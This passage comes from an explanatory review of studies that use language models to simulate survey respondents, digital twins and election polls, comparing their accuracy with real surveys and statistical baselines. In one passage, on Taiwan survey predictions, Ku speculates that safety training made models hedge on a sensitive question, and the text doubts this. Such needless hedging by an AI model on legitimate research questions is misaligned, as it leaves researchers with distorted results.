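| No model: average of neighboring countries | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the country's name, and adding details about the person did not improve it. Within a country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real individuals, with a median correlation of no more than 0.03. A simple regression on five demographic characteristics reached 0.21, so the characteristics carried information that the models did not use.

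Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries ranked countries about as well as the model did, and it came much closer to the actual levels on 41 of the 42 questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging requires real survey data from the neighbors. But such data often exists, so averaging is sensible to try before paying for a simulation.

On 11 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. One of the worst was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. This happened mostly because of the answer scale. On ten of the 11 questions, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only the numbers. When Chuyao Wang named both ends of the scale in words, adding the country improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions tested and on all the others. A researcher could easily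 have mistaken this formatting error for a cultural bias.

These results can't show whether the models' portrayals of countries come from surveys or stereotypes. Human judgments of national character have the same ambiguity, because people tend to agree about what a nation is like even when measured personalities differ from that shared view. Both models were small, and a larger one may well portray each country more accurately.

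Research in Singapore has tested stronger models on several ethnic groups. Tan, Liu and colleagues found in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* that GPT-4.1 picked a subgroup's most common answer only 57.4% of the time. Models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found that they were much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Fine-tuning on survey answers raised accuracy on average but widened the gap between subgroups on some measures.

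*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* also tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on Singaporeans' views of immigration and morality. Every simulated person gave the same answer to eight of the 27 questions. For instance, all of them said that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, while some real respondents did not fully rule it out. Answers about homosexuality were an exception, with about 70% of the spread of real answers, possibly because people have written so much about that disagreement. Real Singaporeans mostly disagreed that immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, averaging 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the simulated average was 1.8 when the model answered the questions in separate batches.

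Results like these are common. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) lists 19 evaluations of differences between subgroups and concludes that accuracy varies by demographic group, country and culture. Pollsters such as Pew and Verasight have also found subgroup errors.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Li and colleagues give a simple reason why a model would make everyone in a group agree. Suppose a share p of the group holds opinion A, and the model answers A with probability q. The chance of matching a random member is

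qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If p is more than one half, this rises with q, so a model rewarded for matches should answer A every time, as in the earlier example of two groups. Researchers who write prompts face the same conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that raise this agreement can make the overall distribution less accurate.

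Wang and colleagues blame pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, because its loss function rewards likely outputs. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete. If the model gives answer A a probability of q, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln q when the text contains A and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. If 70% of the texts contain A, the average loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7 but 1.39 when q is 0.99. Pretraining therefore favors matching the true spread of opinion in the text. Post-training is a more plausible cause, because it often rewards one best answer. All four models in their experiment were chat models, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two stages.

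Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, began with a test that used no survey questions. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always chose B, so the instruction did affect the answer. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of cases. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

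A higher temperature can't fix this. The odds of the top option against the second are e^(g/T), where g is the gap between the model's scores for them and T is the temperature. On some tasks, g was at least 14. With a gap of 14, the odds are about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting that OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

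Jang and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. They averaged the total variation distance (0 is a perfect match) over five simple distributions. Instruction tuning, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made all three model families worse. The distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. The developers of OLMo-2 have released versions from every stage of its training, which makes it possible to see where the damage occurs:

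| OLMo-2 after | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.24 |
| Imitating example answers | 0.32 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Other kinds of extra training did not have this effect. A version of Qwen with extra pretraining, mostly on code, scored 0.17, slightly better than the original. Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a pretrained model a quarter at a time, and the distance grew as they added more. This is good evidence that instruction tuning makes sampling worse, although the pretrained models weren't reliable either, and all of them failed on the two distributions with five unequal options.

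Asking the model to write out the whole distribution, instead of giving one answer at a time, nearly eliminated the error on these tasks. The two prompts that did this had an average distance of 0.03, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the eight that asked for single answers, including some with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had specified the distribution, so the model only needed to repeat it, which makes this result less impressive.

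The more informative test used 100 Pew questions whose results were not in the prompt. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 personas with six characteristics each and collected one answer per persona. The average distance from the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the same model once for the percentages, without personas. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not reduce the distance.

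To see why the personas failed, the researchers repeated some of the questions 50 times. In 57% of cases, a persona gave the same answer all 50 times. A persona with six characteristics describes thousands of people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary, even if a single person's might not. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated percentages were worst, they were more accurate than the personas, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49.

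Researchers who need to simulate individual respondents can recover some of the variety by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the persona appears in the prompt. Doing so reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also made the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans more realistic, so it did more than add noise.

A model that can describe a country's opinions may still caricature the groups within it. In the Pew test, GPT-4o stated percentages for the whole population, so the test did not measure whether it could describe how Black women differ from White women. Chen and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their models exaggerated the role of political leaning even when they stated percentages. Asking for percentages therefore works well against missing variety, but probably does not correct stereotypes.

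### Whether larger models will help

The possible causes make different predictions about larger models:

| Cause | Likely effect of a larger model | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders wrote much of the text about a group | Little, if the mix of text stays the same | Text that records who wrote it |
| There is little text by or about a group | Some improvement, if more text exists | New data from the group |
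| Post-training rewards a single best answer | None from size alone, and worse results with more post-training | Rewards that score many answers together |

Wang and colleagues expect misportrayal and flattening to persist in any model trained on today's online text with the usual loss functions. They make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on text labelled with its author's identity. The success of Black names in prompts suggests that the training data already contains some text by group members and that identity labels are a poor way to draw on it. Where no such text exists, making the model larger does not help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet.

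So far, making models larger has helped only a little. Li and colleagues found that Llama's chance of matching a real person on abortion rose from 44% to 47% as the model grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the largest version still reversed its leading answer when they added religion. Kumagae and Kaneko found no consistent advantage for larger models. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered real respondents better than their cheaper counterparts in three of four comparisons, but both clustered more around typical people. More reasoning before each answer had the same effect.

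That pattern fits the post-training explanation but doesn't prove it. Jang and colleagues could compare models before and after instruction tuning only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models often come from later generations with different training, so differences between them and smaller models could have several causes. Misportrayal is the least certain case, because the comparison with outsiders used models from 2023 and the later studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, which can't detect phrasing such as "Hey girl!"

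## Digital twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

Personas built from a few demographic facts tend towards stereotypes. Digital twins are meant to avoid this by giving the model far more information about one person. Two large American projects have tested them, and their headline results look very different. In the first, the twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey. In the second, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20.

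### A thousand two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each person for two hours on average, using the script of an existing study, the American Voices Project, and adding its own follow-up questions. The scripted questions covered, for example, people's life stories and whether they or anyone close to them had ever been arrested. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

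Building a twin from a transcript doesn't require training the model. The researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate the interviewee and added the survey questions. They built other twins from survey answers, or from the transcript and survey answers together, after removing the answers each twin had to predict.

The participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a 44-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. On the General Social Survey, they gave the same answer as before only 79.5% of the time. Park and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a twin to predict people better than they predict themselves, so they divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency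 and call the result normalized accuracy.

The well-known 85% is a normalized figure. A later version of the paper, which left out 27 questions that nearly repeated interview questions, reports 83% for the interview twins. These twins matched 65.7% of the real answers, on questions with an average of 3.3 options, and dividing 65.7 by 79.5 gives the normalized 83%.

Dividing by consistency raises every score, including the scores of methods that use no information about the person. The newest version of the study replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5:

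| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

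The useful part of the normalized scale therefore starts at about 75%, not at zero. Interview twins close half of the gap between 75% and 100%, twins with both sources close two thirds, and demographic facts close about a twentieth. Interviews are still clearly better than demographic facts, but closing half the gap sounds less impressive than 85%.

Most of the benefit doesn't require a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the GPT-4o twins' normalized accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries didn't reduce accuracy on this survey, so the twins must have relied on the facts people mentioned rather than how they talked.

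The interviews also made accuracy more equal between groups. With GPT-4o and demographic facts alone, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 12.4 percentage points, and interviews cut it to 7.9. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points. With Claude Opus 5.5, the political gap was 7.9 points using demographics, 6.9 using interviews, 5.2 using interviews and survey answers together, and 4.5 using survey answers alone. People's own consistency differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so the model may not be the cause of the remaining gap. Gaps by education also shrank, but gaps by religious attendance did not.

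The twins were much less useful for predicting treatment effects. In the five experiments, interview twins typically exaggerated the effect about fivefold, and demographic personas about eightfold. A researcher who used the interview twins to choose sample sizes would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition but need 21 to 145, excluding one experiment that had almost no effect on people.

Park and colleagues also made 30 comparisons of effects between subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives. The interview twins showed ten significant differences, eight of which did not appear among the real participants. Some of those eight may be real but too small for a sample of this size to detect. Even so, anyone who used these results to tailor messages to groups would mostly be acting on differences that nobody has found in people.

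### Nineteen new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) used a questionnaire of 500 questions, which 2,058 Americans answered in four waves. It took an average of 2.4 hours per person and covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known biases and reactions to prices. Anyone can download the data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their plans and a list of 164 outcomes before collecting data. The outcomes included how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin, answering the same questions with that person's full record in the prompt.

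Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
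| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record beat demographics by more than chance on correlation, but not on accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might say 3 for both, while full twins might say 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

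A campaign deciding whom to contact may only need to rank people. Suppose twin scores and real attitudes both follow a bell curve, and the campaign contacts the tenth of people whose twins look most favorable. With a correlation of 0.20, about 64% of them will actually be more favorable than the median person, compared with about 60% using demographics alone and 50% picking at random. More than two hours of questions per person therefore yields about four more such people per hundred contacts than demographics alone. The ranking also doesn't identify which people a message would persuade.

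### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five ways the twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues later checked their Claude Opus 5.5 twins for the same faults.

Insufficient individuation means that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all scales converted to 0–1, the twins' answers differed by 0.175 from those of a model given no personal information and by 0.252 from those of the real people. The twins of Park and colleagues did better, matching the participants 70% to 73% of the time and the model's default answers 64% to 67% of the time.

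The evidence for stereotyping is that the full twins were closer to demographics-only twins (0.132) than to real people. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because real answers contain random variation that no simulation could predict, while two simulations from one model share its tendencies. Park and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only answers that people gave both times they were asked. On those answers, interview twins matched the person slightly more often than they matched the demographic prediction. But their attitudes were still too closely tied to ideology, with an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for real people and 0.57 for demographic personas.

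Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues also found the lowest accuracy among people with little schooling or very low incomes, but those people's own answers changed the most over two weeks. The two studies disagree on politics, since Park and colleagues' interview-based twins were least accurate for moderates. Different accuracy measures may explain this. An answer in the middle of a scale is never far from any prediction, so predictions for moderates score well when near misses earn credit but lose that advantage when only exact matches count.

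The twins showed unusual ideological biases. They gave more trusting answers about other people than their human counterparts did, and more often accepted higher taxes to improve everyone's healthcare. They were also more favourable to technology, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily and rating online targeting as less intrusive. A company that asked twins whether customers mind targeted advertising would therefore underestimate customers' objections.

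The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins are better informed and more logical than people. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they showed some common biases only when the bias came from a famous experiment. For example, they showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic test but none in a new one. The models had probably learned the published result in training, so famous experiments are a poor way to validate a twin.

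Interviews didn't fix the twins' behavior in most of the economic games either. In the trust game, a player sends money to a partner, the researchers triple it, and the partner decides how much to return. Real people sent 68% of their money, while interview twins sent 51%. Partners returned 47% of the tripled sum, so sending everything would have earned the most, and "hyper-rational" seems the wrong word for sending less. The model sent 50% when it had no personal information, so the twins mostly repeated its default.

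### Why the two projects look so different

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measure accuracy. Park and colleagues divide the twins' scores by people's own consistency, while Peng and colleagues report raw figures. They also calculate correlations differently. For personality, Park and colleagues correlate each person's five trait scores with their twin's. A simulation can do well on this measure just by giving everyone a typical profile, and demographic personas scored 0.73. Peng and colleagues correlate answers to one question across people, so knowing the typical answer doesn't raise the score.

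Even for the same twins, scores depend on the measure. On the personality test, the Claude interview twins scored 0.83 within persons and 0.56 across people. In the economic games, they scored 0.48 within persons and 0.11 across people, which is below the average that Peng and colleagues found.

The measures can't fully explain the gap between the interview twins' results and those of the 19 studies, though. On the six General Social Survey questions with numerical answers, the interview twins' correlation across people was 0.67, more than three times the average in the 19 studies.

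The rest probably comes from the questions. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, and somebody who tells their life story for two hours will mention many of these things. Interview twins matched 80% of answers about background and work, where people's own consistency was 86%. For confidence in institutions, the figures were 61% and 74%. Removing the 27 near-duplicates still left some questions whose answers a transcript reveals. Peng and colleagues asked about topics less closely related to the data on each person, such as the creativity of new ideas, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't think an interview about fashion would be useful for predicting answers about exercise.

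A German study supports this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. They used only open models and the same kinds of measures as Peng and colleagues. Their best setups reached an accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation of 0.59. Choosing the best of 60 combinations of model and method inflates these figures a little, but the correlation is still about three times as high as the one Peng and colleagues found. Better models are unlikely to explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no alternative raised their correlation above 0.23.

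Interviewing people about a closely related topic may not be enough to predict how they will judge something new. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they work, then had the workers' digital twins rate ideas for new AI products. The twins reproduced the overall distribution of ratings but not the ratings of individual workers.

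### Twins against ordinary statistics

A low correlation could mean that the model uses a person's record poorly or that the record contains little useful information. To distinguish these possibilities, Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' records and real answers, then predicted everyone else's answers. Even when it was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. Most of what people answered in these studies could not be predicted from their 500 earlier answers. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but only the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

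Park and colleagues got a similar result from a similar comparison. Decision trees trained on 200 people's answers to a question matched 69.8% of other people's answers, about the same as interview twins. With 841 people, the trees reached 72.6%, level with twins built from both interviews and surveys. In both projects, a twin built from one source ranked people or matched their answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 200 real answers to the question. Anyone who can ask 200 people, and already has records on the rest, gains little from twins, whose advantage is on questions that nobody has asked yet.

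Ku's July 2026 study made the same comparison in Taiwan. In this test, which Ku calls cross-survey transfer, the models received five demographic facts about a respondent and 28 of the respondent's answers to an election survey, then predicted 14 others.

Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A regression on demographics scored 47.0%, so demographics added almost nothing. The best language model scored 52.1%. A random forest, another method built from decision trees, scored 58.3% with the same facts about each person. The respondents' other answers therefore contained useful information, but the language model improved on the most common answer by only about half as much as the forest did. Ku describes the language model as reaching roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy, but always giving the most common answer already reaches 80% on that measure, which is the same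 problem as with normalized accuracy.

The forest learned from about 960 people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. The language models had no such examples, but their prompts included the population's overall distribution of answers, and each question had a related one among the 28.

The averages also hide large differences between topics. The language models averaged 67% and the forest 66% on which party would best improve welfare. The models scored only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, while the forest scored 56%. Ku suspects that safety training made the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But two of the three models gave a wider spread of answers than real respondents did, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. The forest could hardly have scored 56% on an eleven-point scale unless one answer was very common, so the models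 may simply have chosen that answer too rarely.

### The money behind twins

Investors are already funding companies in this field, although these questions remain unsettled. Simile, a company that grew out of the interview study and sells simulations of human behavior, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann. Peng and colleagues also mention Aaru, a competitor that raised money in late 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Pollsters, including Verasight and Pew, have tried digital twins of their own panel members.

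Three of the researchers behind the interview study, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, are cofounders of Simile, and a fourth, Robb Willer, owns equity in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The newest version does include the exaggerated treatment effects and the failures in the economic games. Other researchers can apply for the survey answers and the twins' predictions, but they can't rebuild the interview-based twins because the interviews aren't available to them. Participants agreed only to academic use, and transcripts are hard to anonymize.

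Interviews are also expensive to collect. Participants received $60 for the first session and $30 for the second. Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that companies could instead use data they already have, such as customer databases, loyalty programs and repeated surveys. Their test used an academic survey with more than 900 answers per person, and supermarket purchase records would surely reveal less about someone's opinions. But if such records are good enough, companies could make twins of people who never agreed to it.

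## Pollsters' tests against real surveys and the 2026 Senate elections

Polling organizations are well placed to test simulated respondents because they regularly interview real people and can ask questions that no model has been trained on. They also have an interest in the outcome. Verasight, which has published six reports on simulated samples, sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulations could replace them. Pew Research Center is a nonprofit, but its work also depends on interviewing the public. Verasight describes its procedures in detail, including its prompts, so other researchers can check whether the firm designed its tests to make simulation fail. Some of its results favor simulation.

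In Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins did poorly overall and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the study's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

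Large errors for both Republicans and Black adults could come from exaggerating the differences between groups, which would make simulated Republicans too conservative and simulated Black adults too liberal, or from a left-leaning bias, which would make both too liberal. Pew also looked at questions on current events and at differences between AI models. Verasight's reports give detailed figures on both.

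### Verasight's early tests

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) started from a Verasight poll of 1,500 American adults. Morris turned each respondent's demographics, ideology and party into a persona and told each model to return the single most likely answer. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, was off by 4 points on average for the whole population, and the worst by 23. GPT-4o-mini put disapproval of President Trump at 60%, when the real figure was 55%.

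The errors were larger for subgroups, averaging 8 points. Among simulated Black adults, 85% disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of real Black adults. A representative poll of this size includes about 180 Black adults, so sampling alone would typically produce an error of 3.4 points, far less than the 15-point gap. The model also recorded about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving, and about as many people who approved as disapproving. Many of these mistakes cancelled out in the overall result.

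Morris then asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. The debate was newer than the model's training data.

| | Limit zoning rules | Keep them unchanged | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Simulation | 59% | 41% | 0% |

The simulation got the winning side wrong and produced no "don't know" answers. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of the error, because even among real people who took a side, 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the simulated figure.

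Newer models and more information did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5 and o3 were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Showing the model 50 real people's answers to the same question raised the topline error from 4 to 6 points. Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* used GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the vote for Congress improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse, and the simulation was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration.

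A pollster therefore can't assume that the newest model will give the best results. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large academic survey and also found that results differed widely between models and were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The differences between models make Morris's figure of 4 points slightly flattering, because Morris picked the best model after seeing the results.

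The next test covered far more topics. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put the questions to 2,000 adults, and simulated the same people with GPT-5.2. On 52 questions that allowed only one answer, the average error was 14.5 points. Political questions had the smallest error, 12.1 points, and health care questions had the largest, 23.4 points.

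The simulation failed on questions that allowed several answers, such as which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight. Across all such questions, the simulated respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real people chose.

### The strongest version Verasight could build

After these failures, Verasight tried to give the method its best chance. Its June 2026 pipeline had five steps:

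1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from census records, with their real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Add facts about each person's local area, such as median income and the 2020 presidential vote.
3. Assign each person a party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews.
4. Give GPT-5.4 the profile and ask for the probability of each answer to 16 survey questions.
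5. Weight the results to match the population.

The prompt also included some of the pollsters' own knowledge, in the form of expected rates of "don't know" answers. These were 18% to 35% on obscure policies but only 2% to 5% on Trump's approval. This fixes the fault in the zoning question, but only because the pollsters already knew roughly what those rates should be.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
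|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| All 16 questions, whole population | 6.6 |
| All 16 questions, independents | 10.4 |
| All 16 questions, Republicans | 11.7 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats | 13.8 |
| Awareness of US military action in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors in the first two results are close to what sampling alone would produce in a poll of 1,000 people, which Verasight estimated by repeatedly drawing samples of that size from its own interviews. But an ordinary regression would probably have come close too, given the same information. According to Verasight, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions. The firm had also weighted its simulated people to match the political attitudes of the same 15,000 respondents whose answers served as the benchmark.

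The pipeline was also expensive. Verasight estimates that 15,000 interviews, enough for fifteen polls of 1,000 people, cost $65,000 to $70,000.

Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the topline error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the error for party groups stayed at about 11 points. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude left the overall error essentially unchanged. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated people all used the news summary as a guide to their answers. Having the model reason through each profile before answering helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

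Verasight attributes about 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the attitudes it assigned in step 3, and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That subtraction probably understates the language model's error. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the language model's error would be √(6.6² − 3.6²), or about 5.5 points. This estimate is also rough, because the 3.6 points measure errors in the assigned attitudes themselves, and nobody knows how much those errors distorted the 16 answers.

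### New questions and nonpartisan questions

The obvious explanation for these results is that the models learned the answers from published polls. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, but a model's training data can't include polls about an event that happened after it was trained. The zoning and Venezuela results fit this explanation.

But both questions were also hard because party is a weak predictor of the answers. The Venezuela question measured awareness rather than opinion. It asked how much people had heard about the strikes, which depends on how closely they follow the news.

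Some other questions distinguish between the two explanations. Morris and Leff asked people whether they would like to visit "Trump Land", a made-up theme park. The model's training data is unlikely to include a poll about it, yet the error was only 3.8 points. Americans have argued about statehood for Washington, DC, for decades, so the training data had plenty of material on it, but Verasight's pipeline was off by 8.8 points. It was off by 6.5 points on single-payer health care, another old debate.

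These are only a few questions from tests with different models, so they only suggest that a new question can be easy to simulate if people answer it along party lines. Memory of published results probably still helps, since Claude Fable 5.2 did far better on the widely published General Social Survey than on other surveys in the tests by Bang and colleagues. Simulations may be most useful to pollsters for partisan questions that nobody has asked before, but there is little reason to trust them on most nonpartisan questions.

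### The 2026 Senate elections

Elections allow a stricter test because the result comes from outside the polling industry and no model can have memorized it in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. Five weeks before the election, the firm drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million types of people, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification. It used GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

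Verasight compared these forecasts, and polling averages from the same day, with the vote count as of November 5, two days after the election. The errors below are in the margin between the two main candidates. The third row follows from the first two, since the squared total error equals the squared average lean plus the squared remaining error.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
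| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error remaining without that lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. But the polls also leaned Republican, so voters moving towards Democrats in the last five weeks may explain part of the lean. On average, the simulation was only 1.9 points more Republican than the polls.

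The test supports Verasight's claim that the simulation did not beat real polls, but it is much weaker evidence that simulations are worse. If the errors in all 14 races were independent, two equally accurate methods would produce a gap this large in the polls' favor about one time in six. That figure is only a rough guide, because both methods were used on the same races under the same national mood, so the errors are not really independent. The two methods differed by only one race in picking winners.

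Besides polls, the simulation could be compared with a forecast that shifts every state's 2024 result by the same national swing. The personas already reflected how each state voted in 2024, so if this forecast did as well without a language model, the personas would have added nothing.

The simulation was least accurate for people without a firm attachment to a party, including many of the voters campaigns compete for hardest. Verasight compared its subgroup estimates with the CNN Voter Poll and found the largest errors among young voters, independents who lean towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also inaccurate for independents in elections from 2012 to 2020, so this weakness has persisted through several generations of models.

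An academic team made the opposite error when it simulated voters in the same season's House elections. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave each persona a biography, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. They then took each persona through the stages that psychologists think people go through when answering survey questions. Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

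The richer personas were more Democratic than personas with demographics alone. This shift was in the right direction according to the polls, but much too large. Personas that saw news gave Democrats a larger lead than those that did not, although this difference was very uncertain.

Jonaitis and colleagues used a single week and compared their estimate with polls instead of results, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, one simulation was well to the right of its benchmark and the other well to the left. Pollsters can't apply one general correction for the political bias of simulated voters, because its direction depends on how the simulation is built.

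### Exaggerated or compressed differences

Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while the simulations in Verasight's two latest tests understated them. In the June test, GPT-5.4's simulated answers for both Democrats and Republicans were closer to an even split than the real ones. In the Senate test, the simulated gaps between demographic groups were too narrow but mostly went in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79.

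The difference may come from how the researchers recorded the answers. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model has a cautious version of the truth, giving members of the first group a 55% chance of support and members of the second a 45% chance:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model's probabilities, averaged | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
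| Each persona gives its likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The same model narrows the gap when researchers average its probabilities and exaggerates it when they make each persona pick one answer. Making personas pick one answer also makes opinions look nearly universal, as they did in Pew's test.

Verasight's own series fits this explanation. In 2025, when Morris asked for the most likely answer, disapproval of Trump was 15 points above the national figure among real Black adults and 25 points above it among simulated ones. The two later tests used probabilities, and both found compression. The explanation doesn't cover all of the 2025 data, however. Real adults in the "other race" category disapproved of Trump slightly more than the country did, but the simulated ones disapproved far less. The simulation was wrong about this group, and no way of recording answers would have turned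 a correct estimate into that result.

Morris and Leff's results seem to contradict the explanation. They asked for one answer per persona, yet report that the model, on average, gave too much support to unpopular options and too little to popular ones. Their evidence is a regression of simulated shares on real ones, which had a slope of 0.82.

But a slope below 1 can also come from picking the wrong option. If x is the real share, y the simulated share and e the error y − x, a slope of 0.82 implies

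Var(y) = Var(e) + 0.64 Var(x).

The simulated shares are therefore more spread out than the real ones if the standard deviation of the errors is more than 0.6 times that of the real shares. The errors averaged 14.5 points, so their standard deviation was at least about that large. The real shares would need a standard deviation above 24 points to be more spread out than the simulated ones, which is unlikely because the questions had about six options each and the average share was only 17%. The simulated answers were probably too extreme overall and often extreme on the wrong options, which is what single answers would produce.

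Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues' models exaggerated the role of political leaning even when they stated percentages. Between its 2025 and June 2026 tests, Verasight also replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 and assigned each simulated person a party instead of using a real respondent's party.

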